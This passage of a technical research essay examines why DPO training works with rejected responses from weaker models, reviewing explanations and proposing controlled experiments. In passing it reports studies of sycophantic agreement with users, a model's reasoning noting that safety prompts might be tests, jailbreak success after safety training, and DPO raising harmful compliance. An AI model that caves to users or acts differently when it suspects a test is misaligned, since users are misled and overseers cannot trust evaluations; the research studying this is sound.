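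Concentration may explain more of Lee and colleagues' odd result that DPO helped with all four combinations of correct and incorrect solutions, even when the chosen solution was incorrect and the rejected one was correct. They sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7, where a sharper distribution could plausibly raise scores by a point or two whichever solution was labelled as chosen. This explanation fits Olmo 3 Think less well, because DPO also improved that model's results when it had 32 attempts at each problem.

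Won, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Differential Information* that DPO on general instruction data does the opposite, spreading a model's probability more widely. They take the ratio of the target policy's probability to the reference model's for each response, then rescale the ratios to sum to one. If the resulting distribution has higher entropy (is more spread out) than the reference model, they expect training to flatten the policy. For Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, they estimated this distribution's entropy at 464 to 696 nats, depending on beta, compared with 375 for the reference model. The probability of chosen responses also fell during training.

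This isn't strong evidence of flattening, because Won and colleagues give only a qualitative argument linking that entropy to the policy's shape. Squeezing would also lower the probability of chosen responses. Their comparison of DPO with a variant designed to sharpen the policy is more useful. The variant raises the probability of the chosen response and either maintains or lowers that of the rejected one. It did better than DPO on eight question-answering benchmarks but worse on WildBench, a test of open-ended instructions (1130 against 1142 to 1147 Elo points after training on one of the two datasets). Sharpening may therefore help on questions with one right answer and do little for chat.

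### A brake on imitation

Perhaps the model learns from the chosen response, and the rejected one only keeps imitation from going too far. Pan and colleagues' theory supports this when the rejected responses are the model's own unselected answers, because these do little more than pull the model back towards the reference model. They also find that the quality of the chosen responses matters most, which fits this explanation.

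If that were the whole explanation, DPO should leave a student's performance between its starting level and the level reached by SFT on the same chosen responses. Several results fall outside that range. In Geng and colleagues' GSM8K example and in Olmo 3 Think, SFT on the chosen responses lowered performance, while DPO with the same responses raised it.

Imitation could still explain the results if a little of it helps and a lot hurts, especially since the SFT runs used higher learning rates. That would not explain why Llama 3.1 8B improved when trained on its own greedy answers, which gave it nothing new to imitate, but the gain there was only 0.4 points. The experiments with Qwen 2.5 72B provide better evidence. SFT on its responses improved Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but DPO with the same responses as chosen and the 32B or 14B model's responses as rejected pushed the student below its starting point.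 If the rejected responses only limited a helpful kind of imitation, they could remove the benefit but would not make the student worse than before training.

Lee and colleagues' science results point weakly in the same direction, though the differences could easily be noise. Replacing a correct rejected solution with an incorrect one raised the score by about 0.5 points, whether or not the chosen solution was correct. Replacing an incorrect chosen solution with a correct one raised it by only 0.1 to 0.2 points.

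The brake account is most plausible when the chosen responses are much better than the student's own, as in Pan and colleagues' experiments. It does not explain the central result when the chosen responses are weak.

### Following each half of the gradient

All of these comparisons look at models after training. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* follows the chosen and rejected halves of the gradient through a whole DPO run. The method is called endpoint probing:

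1. Train a model with DPO and save checkpoints along the way.
2. Let the final model answer a set of held-out prompts by greedy decoding. These answers are the endpoints.
3. At each checkpoint, compute the gradient of the SFT loss on the endpoints, and separately the gradients of the chosen and rejected halves of the DPO loss.
4. Take the inner product of the endpoint gradient with each half. A positive value means that a small step on that half alone would make the final answers more likely.

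The inner product is a first-order approximation, but it tracked the actual effect of single steps almost perfectly. The main runs trained Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B on UltraFeedback after SFT.

On held-out UltraFeedback prompts, the chosen half accounted for nearly all of Pythia's movement towards its final answers. On Anthropic-HH prompts, the rejected half switched from pushing Pythia away from its final answers to pushing it towards them, while the chosen half did the reverse. So negatives might matter most for how DPO generalises to prompts unlike those in its data, which would be a good explanation for benchmark gains that imitation can't account for.

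A push towards the final answers isn't necessarily an improvement, however. If negatives cause most of the drift late in training, the rejected half will match the endpoints whether the drift is good or bad. The study therefore also removed each half of the loss at the stage when it pushed away from the endpoints:

| Ablation | Pythia-2.8B | Qwen3-1.7B | Effect on win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on the chosen half only, from the start | Up to step 3,000 | Up to step 120 | Lower than DPO |
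| Train on the rejected half only, later on | From step 6,000 | From step 180 | Lower than DPO |

So both halves were useful even while they opposed the final answers. The early ablation is also relevant to the brake account, because it trains on the chosen responses with DPO's loss weight and learning rate. It still did worse than full DPO, so the difference between SFT and DPO isn't only due to the strength of the updates.

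The study's improved version of DPO makes this harder to interpret. It gradually shifts weight from the chosen half to the rejected half,

$$\mathcal{L} = 2(1-\lambda_t)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{chosen}} + 2\lambda_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rejected}}$$

with $\lambda_t$ rising from 0 to 1. The schedule selected for Qwen3-1.7B uses only chosen responses for the first 100 steps and only rejected ones after step 200. That is close to applying both harmful ablations in turn, yet the win rate went up. Alternative schedules reached 84 to 88% on Qwen3-1.7B, against 72% for standard DPO, and 70 to 78% on Llama3-8B, against 67%.

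The two findings may be compatible. The early ablation measured models partway through training, and a temporary drop in performance could lead to gains later. The new schedule also doubles the half that remains, which the ablations did not do. But the findings leave it unclear whether negatives are needed early on. The win rates come from a judge model and aren't corrected for length, so longer answers could account for some of the gain.

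The two halves also swapped roles in the same way when Qwen3-1.7B trained on fresh pairs of its own responses, ranked by a reward model. This was a single run, but it suggests that the reversal comes from DPO's loss and not from off-policy data. In two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, the negative half pushed the model away from the final answers throughout training.

### Learning a ratio between two sources

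In the remaining explanation, DPO estimates how much more likely one source is to produce a response than another. Pan and colleagues' formula for the optimal policy already contains such a ratio. It divides the response's probability among chosen responses by its probability among rejected ones, raises the result to the power $1/\beta$, and multiplies that by the reference model's probability.

Won and colleagues turn the question round and ask which negatives would produce a given target. If the chosen responses come from the reference model itself and the target policy is $\pi^*$, the ideal source of rejected responses is

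$$\pi_r(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}$$

Setting $\pi_c = \pi_{\text{ref}}$ in Pan and colleagues' formula and solving for $\pi_r$ gives the same result. Ideal negatives therefore contain more of whatever the target should produce less often.

At the usual beta of 0.1, the ideal negatives are wrong only slightly more often than the reference model's answers. Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 50% of the time and the target model should be right 80% of the time. The ideal source of negatives is then right 46.5% of the time, compared with 20% at a beta of 1.

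Text from a much weaker model is very different from what the ideal source would produce. At a beta of 0.1, the ideal source produces a response 1,000 times as often as the reference model only if the target makes that response about $10^{30}$ times rarer than the reference model does. The 500-token negative in the earlier TOPR example is $e^{500}$ times likelier under the model that wrote it than under the model in training, so the matching target would lower its log-probability by about 5,000 nats. DPO runs typically stop after a change of tens of nats, so with very unlikely negatives the optimum has little practical importance, and the early steps towards it matter much more.

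A ratio is also hard to learn from sources that barely overlap. If the reference model never writes anything like the weaker model's text, any feature that identifies which model wrote a response separates the two responses in every pair perfectly, and the data place no finite limit on the ratio. Won and colleagues assume that every response has some probability under every model, which is formally true but doesn't help with a finite dataset. The overlap problem fits Curci and colleagues' finding that students trained on a single pair of models became very good at telling chosen from rejected responses without a matching gain on benchmarks.

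Won and colleagues tested the formula only on small artificial distributions, where DPO recovered the intended target better than four other losses. For language models, they compared DPO with a version that has no reference model. This comparison supports the log-ratio in the loss but doesn't test their ideal negatives.

### How the sampled responses shape the result

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study a related problem in which both responses come from the same source and a judge decides between them. They work mainly with IPO, a close relative of DPO whose optimum has a simple form. In the notation used here,

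$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\!\big(w(y)/\beta\big)$$

where $w(y)$ is how often response $y$ would win against a response from that source. What the model learns about a response therefore depends on the opponents it meets.

Suppose a good answer beats a fair one 70% of the time and a bad one 95% of the time, and the fair answer beats the bad one 90% of the time. The table shows how much IPO at a beta of 0.1 multiplies the odds between neighbouring answers.

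| Source of responses | Good against fair | Fair against bad |
|---|---|---|
| 60% good, 30% fair, 10% bad | × 6.4 | × 22 |
| 10% good, 10% fair, 80% bad | × 2.2 | × 47 |

Bad negative examples train the model to avoid bad answers, but they do little to help it distinguish good answers from fair ones, since both are preferred to a bad answer nearly every time. This may be one reason why the benefit of making negatives worse levels off.

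Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the preferences, sampling more of the better responses makes the policy concentrate more on the best ones. A model that already writes good answers samples this way when it trains on its own outputs, so a source full of poor answers should concentrate the policy less on the best responses than on-policy sampling does. This counts somewhat against the idea that weak negatives work mainly by concentrating the policy, though the theory describes the final optimum rather than the path of training, where squeezing occurs.

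The source of the responses does not change DPO's optimum if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and the source covers every response. Real preferences rarely follow the model exactly, and Chen and colleagues find a similar dependence on sampling when preferences deviate from it. Their assumptions fit pools of judged responses better than data from a fixed pair of models, where the label depends only on which model wrote the response.

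Repeated rounds can make concentration much worse. If each round replaces the reference model with the latest policy and preferences are consistent, the policy eventually gives all its probability to one response. If preferences run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, the policy can oscillate forever. In one example, each answer in the circle beats the next 70% of the time, and the reference model mostly follows the current policy (a weight of 0.9). With only on-policy samples, the policy oscillates when beta is below about 0.26. If half the samples come from a fixed outside source, it oscillates only when beta is below 0.13. Outside responses can therefore make training more stable, regardless of what the model learns from their content. Chen and colleagues simulated these updates on tables of preferences among four responses, built from human ratings, and did not train a language model.

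### Which explanations can hold together

The ratio formula shows that several of the accounts describe the same process under different conditions. The table assumes a beta of 1 for simplicity.

| Chosen responses | Rejected responses | Optimal policy | Resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a better source | From the reference model | $\pi_c$ | Imitation with a brake |
| From the reference model | Random text of fixed length | $\pi_{\text{ref}}^2$, rescaled | Concentration |
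| From a weak model | From a weaker relative | $\pi_{\text{ref}} \cdot \pi_c / \pi_r$, rescaled | Cancellation |

In the middle row, the negatives are random text, which is equally likely whatever it contains, so dividing by its probability only changes the scale. The policy becomes a sharpened copy of the reference model, equivalent to applying a temperature of 0.5 to whole responses. Negatives can therefore concentrate the policy even when they carry no information about quality. A weaker model's responses probably sharpen the student because they are noisier than its own, and also steer it away from the particular mistakes they contain.

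The cancellation and ratio-estimation explanations are compatible because the logarithm of a ratio is a difference, so whatever the two sources share cancels out. Both are consistent with the results on unfamiliar prompts, since a ratio learned on one set of prompts doesn't determine what happens on others. Endpoint probing suggests that the rejected half has more influence on unfamiliar prompts.

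The evidence conflicts with these explanations only when one is taken to account for the whole effect. Concentration alone can't explain why reversing the headings pairs reversed the result, and a brake alone can't explain why the same 72B responses helped when paired with some negatives and hurt when paired with others. For recipes that pair responses from a weak model with responses from a weaker one, the best-supported explanation is that the model learns from the difference between them. Where the chosen responses come from a much stronger model, as in Olmo 3 Think, imitation probably contributes as well. It remains unclear how much of the useful difference is quality and how much is style.

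## Which experiments would settle how off-policy negatives work?

An experiment that separates the effect of quality from that of style has to change one property of the rejected response and hold the others fixed. Outside researchers can do this by rerunning Olmo 3's DPO stage with altered data, because Ai2 publishes the intermediate checkpoints and training recipes.

Many of the effects are about one point on a benchmark average, which is too small to detect reliably with single runs. If runs that differ only in their random seed have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 0.7 points. Five runs per condition reduce it to 0.3. Each condition also needs its own learning rate search, because a rate that suits one set of negatives may be too high for another.

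### Swapping the authors

Take a student and another model, and collect many answers from each to the same prompts. A judge scores the answers, and the experimenter picks a good and a bad one from each author, matched for score and length. This gives four datasets, one for each combination of chosen and rejected author. Let $S_{so}$ be the benchmark score after training with the student's answers as chosen and the other model's as rejected, and name the other three scores in the same way. Then

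$$\text{effect of rejected author} = \tfrac{1}{2}(S_{so} + S_{oo}) - \tfrac{1}{2}(S_{ss} + S_{os})$$

In two of the datasets, authorship reveals which response is the chosen one. One of them is on each side of the subtraction, so the clue cancels if it does equal harm in both. Its own effect is

$$\text{effect of the clue} = \tfrac{1}{2}(S_{so} + S_{os}) - \tfrac{1}{2}(S_{ss} + S_{oo})$$

If it makes no difference which model wrote the rejected response, weak models are useful only as an easy source of bad answers. If another model's responses work better as negatives than equally bad ones from the model being trained, their text adds something beyond low quality. If they work worse, that would support the case for on-policy negatives.

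Matching introduces the main confound. To match a weak model's typical answers, the experimenter has to use the student's worst ones, and some of those will have low scores only because the judge scored them wrongly. A second judge should therefore rescore the selected answers.

Blank, Ying and colleagues ran part of this experiment in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). They measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. They generated new responses to Olmo 3's prompts with nine models from three families, then trained 15 students on pairs of responses from a larger and a smaller model in the same family, with either model's responses as the chosen ones. With Qwen3 32B's responses as chosen and Qwen3 0.6B's as rejected, the student's rate rose from 12% to 35%. With the labels reversed, it fell from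 12% to 0.6%. SFT on the chosen responses raised the rate less than half as much as DPO did.

Across the 15 students, the logarithm of the ratio between the two authors' own rates explained 76% of the variation. This fits the idea that DPO teaches a ratio between two sources, and concentration alone does not easily explain it. But using the ratio assumes that the two authors have equal and opposite influence. Fitting a separate coefficient for each would show how much the rejected author matters. Larger models also tend to give in more often, so the ratio may partly reflect a gap in ability between the authors.

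The training pairs rarely show the behaviour. Only 11 of them include a user correcting a fact, and a judge model found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. Authors can therefore differ in ways a judge doesn't detect, and matching for quality and length won't remove those differences.

An informal analysis of Olmo 3 Think, posted on a forum in 2026, gives a conflicting result. On a set of safety prompts, the reasoning mentioned that the prompt might be a test in 8% of responses from Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen responses, and in 1.6% from Qwen3 0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones. If DPO shifted the student according to the ratio of these rates, the student should have mentioned it more often after training, but it did so much less often. Imitation of the chosen responses would imply a fall, since the rate in the student's SFT data was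 21%. This is only one checkpoint, but it shows why an experiment should record a behaviour's rate in the student as well as in the two models that wrote the responses.

*More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared several sources of responses for safety training on six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Jailbreaks succeeded least often when the student wrote both responses and a reward model ranked them, and most often when a stronger model or a person wrote the chosen response and the student wrote the rejected one. With GPT-4o's responses as chosen, the training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, and a simple classifier could easily separate the chosen responses from the rejected ones. Scores on general benchmarks hardly differed.

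Neither study controlled for quality differences between the models that wrote the responses, or included a dataset in which the student wrote every chosen response and another model wrote every rejected one. That combination is closest to the original puzzle, and the main evidence about it is still Geng and colleagues' 0.4-point gain.

### Likely and unlikely negatives of equal quality

One experiment would build three datasets that differ mainly in how surprising the negatives are to the student. Each prompt would have one chosen response, used in all three datasets, and perhaps 50 flawed answers collected from several weak models. Among the flawed answers with similar lengths and judge scores, the one with the highest average log-probability per token under the student would go into the first dataset, the one with the lowest into the second, and some intermediate ones into the third.

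Answers that are equally good but differ greatly in likelihood will also differ in style, since the less likely one has to be unusual in some way. One partial remedy is to have a model reword the same flawed answer several times without correcting the mistake. This keeps the content fixed, although style still varies with likelihood.

Equal gains from all three datasets would mean likelihood doesn't matter within that range. If the gains shrank as the negatives became less likely, the original intuition would be roughly right about the outcome but wrong about the reason, because the gradient from unlikely text is large. Larger gains from unlikely negatives would suggest either concentration or an easier contrast. The experiment should compare the datasets at equal average loss weight as well as after equal numbers of steps, because the student may separate the unusual pairs sooner.

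Mouiche and Bahi's gate is a related test, but it weakens unlikely negatives whatever their quality.

### Removing or replacing the rejected gradient

*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* found lower win rates after training on only one half of the DPO gradient, either the chosen half from the start or the rejected half later on. These ablations did not rescale the remaining half, so they changed both the direction and the size of the updates. Removing one half can make an update larger or smaller. For example, if the two halves each have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.8, their difference has length 0.63, so removing the rejected half lengthens the update to 1.

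A more informative experiment would split the rejected gradient $g_r$ into a part along the chosen gradient $g_c$ and a remainder $h$ perpendicular to it. The DPO update is then

$$g_c - g_r = (1-a)\,g_c - h, \qquad a = \frac{g_r \cdot g_c}{\lVert g_c \rVert^2}$$

The factor $1-a$ only changes how strongly the model imitates the chosen response, so it acts as a brake on imitation. Anything else the negative contributes is in $h$.

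After a set number of steps, the experimenter could drop $h$ in one run and replace it with a random vector of the same length in another. If both runs keep the gain, the negative works as a brake. If both lose it, the direction of $h$ matters. If only the run with the random vector keeps it, the benefit comes from noise or larger steps. The experimenter could also take $h$ from pairs written by a different weak model to test whether any poor text supplies a useful direction.

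The loss weight is the main confound, because removing $h$ slows the growth of the margin, which keeps the weight high for longer. Reusing the loss weights recorded from an ordinary DPO run in every variant avoids this. The updates also have to match in length after the optimiser rescales each parameter's gradient, not before.

Negatives can give training a consistent direction without any chosen responses. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* also trained two small Llama models solely to forget 200 examples. At every checkpoint, the gradient pointed towards the answers the final model would give, though the alignment weakened over time. This result doesn't show that the direction was a good one.

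### Negatives that don't answer the prompt

If DPO works by cancelling what the chosen and rejected responses share, it should work only when both answer the same prompt. Training on four versions of the dataset, with the same chosen responses but different rejected ones, would test this.

| Rejected response | Answers the prompt | Has the weak model's style | Is readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weak model's answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
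| Its answer to a similar prompt | No | Yes | Yes |
| Its answer with the words shuffled | No | Partly | No |
| Random tokens | No | No | No |

If random tokens worked as well as real answers, concentration would be enough to explain the gain. If answers to other prompts worked but shuffled text didn't, the student would be learning something general about how the weak model writes. If only real answers to the same prompt worked, that would support cancellation within a shared context.

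However, a student learns to recognize off-topic answers almost immediately. The loss weight on these mismatched negatives then falls to nearly zero, so they look useless only because training on them has stopped. Fixing the loss weight at one half for a short run would keep the comparison fair.

*Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (2026) tested DPO on medical questions, with the correct option as the chosen response and a randomly selected wrong option as the rejected one. DPO reached 60% accuracy with Phi-3-mini and 63% with Qwen2.5-7B, 8 and 14 points below SFT. With Llama-3.2-3B it reached 64%, 7 points above SFT. The training loss for Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-7B fell almost to zero near step 400 before rising again.

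The paper attributes this to the models' prior knowledge, since random wrong answers would help only a model that is still uncertain. Three models are too few to establish that, because they also differ in many other ways. The experiment also doesn't test mismatched text, because a random wrong option still answers the question.

### Which tokens carry the effect

The 500-token negative described earlier has 420 predictable tokens at probability 0.95 and 80 surprising ones at 0.01. One run could penalise only the surprising tokens and another only the predictable ones, but the 80 surprising tokens would produce about four times as much gradient as the 420 predictable ones. Penalising only 21 of the surprising tokens would make the totals roughly equal. A control run could penalise randomly selected tokens with the same total gradient.

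If the surprising tokens alone preserved the gain, annotators could mark each one as a mistake or a matter of style, and further runs could penalise each kind separately. If the predictable tokens alone preserved it, foreign style could hardly be the main cause. As in the other experiments, the loss weight should come from an ordinary run, because leaving tokens out changes the margin, which determines the weight.

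Several recent methods already treat tokens differently:

- *ConfPO* (2025) trains only on tokens whose probability is no higher than the average for their response, on the grounds that these carry the most information about preferences. It does this for both responses, so it can't isolate the negatives.
- *SLIME* (2026) adds a penalty when a rejected token's probability becomes extremely low, because rejected text is often fluent and partly correct. It also adds an SFT term for the chosen response.
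- *GAW-PO* (2026) changes only the rejected side. It reduces the weight of tokens whose penalty would probably interfere with preferred behaviour, and never raises a weight above its value in DPO.

*GAW-PO* comes closest to the proposed experiment, but it selects tokens by estimated interference, which may not coincide with surprise.

### Which of the model's own answers gain

*Rethinking DPO* (2025) notes that during likelihood displacement, probability moves to responses outside the dataset. Whether this is good depends on which of those responses become more likely.

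To find out, sample 20 answers to each of 500 held-out problems, check which are correct, and then apply one small update from rejected responses to a copy of the model. The average change in the answers' log-probability is not informative, because for any update from $\pi$ to $\pi'$

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi'(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = -\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi')$$

The model's own answers always lose log-probability on average, and the size of the loss is just the distance that the model has moved. The useful information is in the differences between answers to the same problem. One can fit

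$$\Delta_i = k_x + b\,q_i + c\,\ell_i$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the change for answer $i$, $k_x$ is a constant for each problem, $q_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $\ell_i$ is the answer's average log-probability per token before the update. Squeezing would appear as a positive $c$ with $b$ near zero. A positive $b$ would mean that penalising the weak model's text favours correct answers beyond what their likelihood explains.

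A competent model's most likely answers are usually right, which makes $b$ and $c$ hard to separate. The most useful test problems are the ones the model usually gets wrong, because on those squeezing makes the right answer rarer, while learning about quality makes it more common.

Endpoint probing already does most of the necessary computation, using 500 training pairs and 500 target answers. But its targets are the final model's answers, regardless of quality. Replacing them with separate sets of the model's correct and incorrect answers would be a small change. The measurement should cover several checkpoints because the role of the rejected response in each pair can reverse during training.

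### DPO against a lower temperature

An experiment to test concentration needs no new training. It would run the model from before DPO at a range of temperatures, pick the best one on a separate set of questions, and compare the model at that temperature with the DPO model at its own best temperature. If the gap disappears, the negatives only did what changing the temperature could have done.

A second check is to measure how often the model succeeds at least once in many attempts. Suppose a model solves one problem 60% of the time and another 10% of the time, and sharpening changes these rates to 90% and 1%. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 35% to 45.5%. But the average chance of at least one success in 32 attempts falls from 98% to 64%, because the model now rarely solves the second problem. A model that has learned something new should improve on both measures, or at least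 not get worse on the second.

Olmo 3 Think passed a version of this test on AIME, though its chosen responses came from a much stronger model. A test in which a weak model wrote both the chosen and rejected responses would better isolate the effect of the negatives. Length and format are confounds. A model that writes longer solutions, or more often puts its answer where the scoring program can find it, will do better over many attempts without reasoning any better. The experiment should give both models the same token limit and count unreadable answers separately.

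### Behaviour that is already rare

Sometimes the purpose of a negative is to suppress a harmful behaviour that the student seldom shows. The question is then whether the penalty lowers an already low rate, and answering it takes a lot of samples. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no occurrence in $n$ independent samples is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

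so a clean set of $n$ samples bounds the rate at about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. A claim that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 clean samples. A single occurrence raises that to about 47,000.

Showing that training reduced the rate takes many more samples. The last column gives the number needed from each model for an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the rate at the 5% significance level.

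| Rate | Clean samples to show it is lower | Samples per model to detect a halving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 470,000 |

The experiment would train two students with the same chosen responses but different negatives. The first student's negatives would show the behaviour, and the second's would be equally bad but not show it. If the rate of the behaviour fell only in the first student, that would mean the penalty works on the behaviour itself. If it fell equally in both, that would be a general effect of DPO. A rise would point to displacement.

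DPO can make a rare behaviour more common. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, OLMo 2 7B almost never complied with harmful requests after SFT. After DPO, it complied 7.6% of the time when the request came with a harmless instruction, such as a word limit. Removing the 30,000 pairs that seemed most responsible and retraining lowered the rate to 2.9%, and swapping their labels instead lowered it to 1.7%. Swapping the labels of 30,000 random pairs also lowered it, to 5.0%, so part of the effect of swapping was not specific to the pairs that seemed responsible. These runs reduced an increase that DPO had caused, so they don't show that a penalty can push a rare behaviour below its original rate.

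The researchers took 100 samples for each of 120 prompts. If all 12,000 had been clean, the bound would have been 0.025%, but only for those prompts. Other kinds of prompt might trigger the behaviour, and 120 clean prompts rule out only triggers that make up more than about 2.5% of similar requests. Broad claims therefore need many prompts as well as many samples. Greedy decoding, which Blank and colleagues used, gives one answer per conversation and would miss a behaviour that appears once in a thousand samples.

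A judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in a thousand will flag about 30 in a clean set of 30,000, so people have to check every flagged response. Missed cases are worse because that check can't catch them, and the bound then applies only to the rate of behaviour the judge detects.

### Tracing a behaviour to the rejected response

Tools that attribute behaviour to preference data could make some of these experiments cheaper. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* takes the difference in the model's internal activations between a pair's chosen and rejected responses, and compares it with the difference between the model's answers after and before DPO. Ranking all of OLMo 2's preference pairs this way cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for a judge model. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels used similar differences to predict, without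 any training, how DPO would change the values that Olmo 3 7B Instruct expresses, with a rank correlation of 0.74. Goodfire makes comparable predictions about behaviours.

These tools don't work for everything. When Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 of the highest-ranked pairs, the student gave in to users just as often. A second method, which selects pairs by how much an instruction to be sycophantic changes their likelihood, did little better than random selection. They conclude that the signal is spread across the whole dataset.

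That seems likely, but the filtering test is weaker evidence than it looks. About 75,000 random pairs were enough to produce the full effect, and removing 60,000 pairs from a dataset of 260,000 still leaves 200,000. The result is evidence against a small group of pairs causing the effect, but not against some pairs contributing moderately more than others.

All these tools also score a pair by the difference between its two responses, so a high score could come from either one. Retraining on modified pairs could show which response matters. One run would take the highest-ranked pairs for a behaviour that filtering does reduce, and replace only the rejected responses with equally poor ones from another model. A second run would replace only the chosen responses. If replacing the rejected responses reduces the behaviour about as much as removing the pairs does, the original negatives were responsible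 for most of the pairs' effect.
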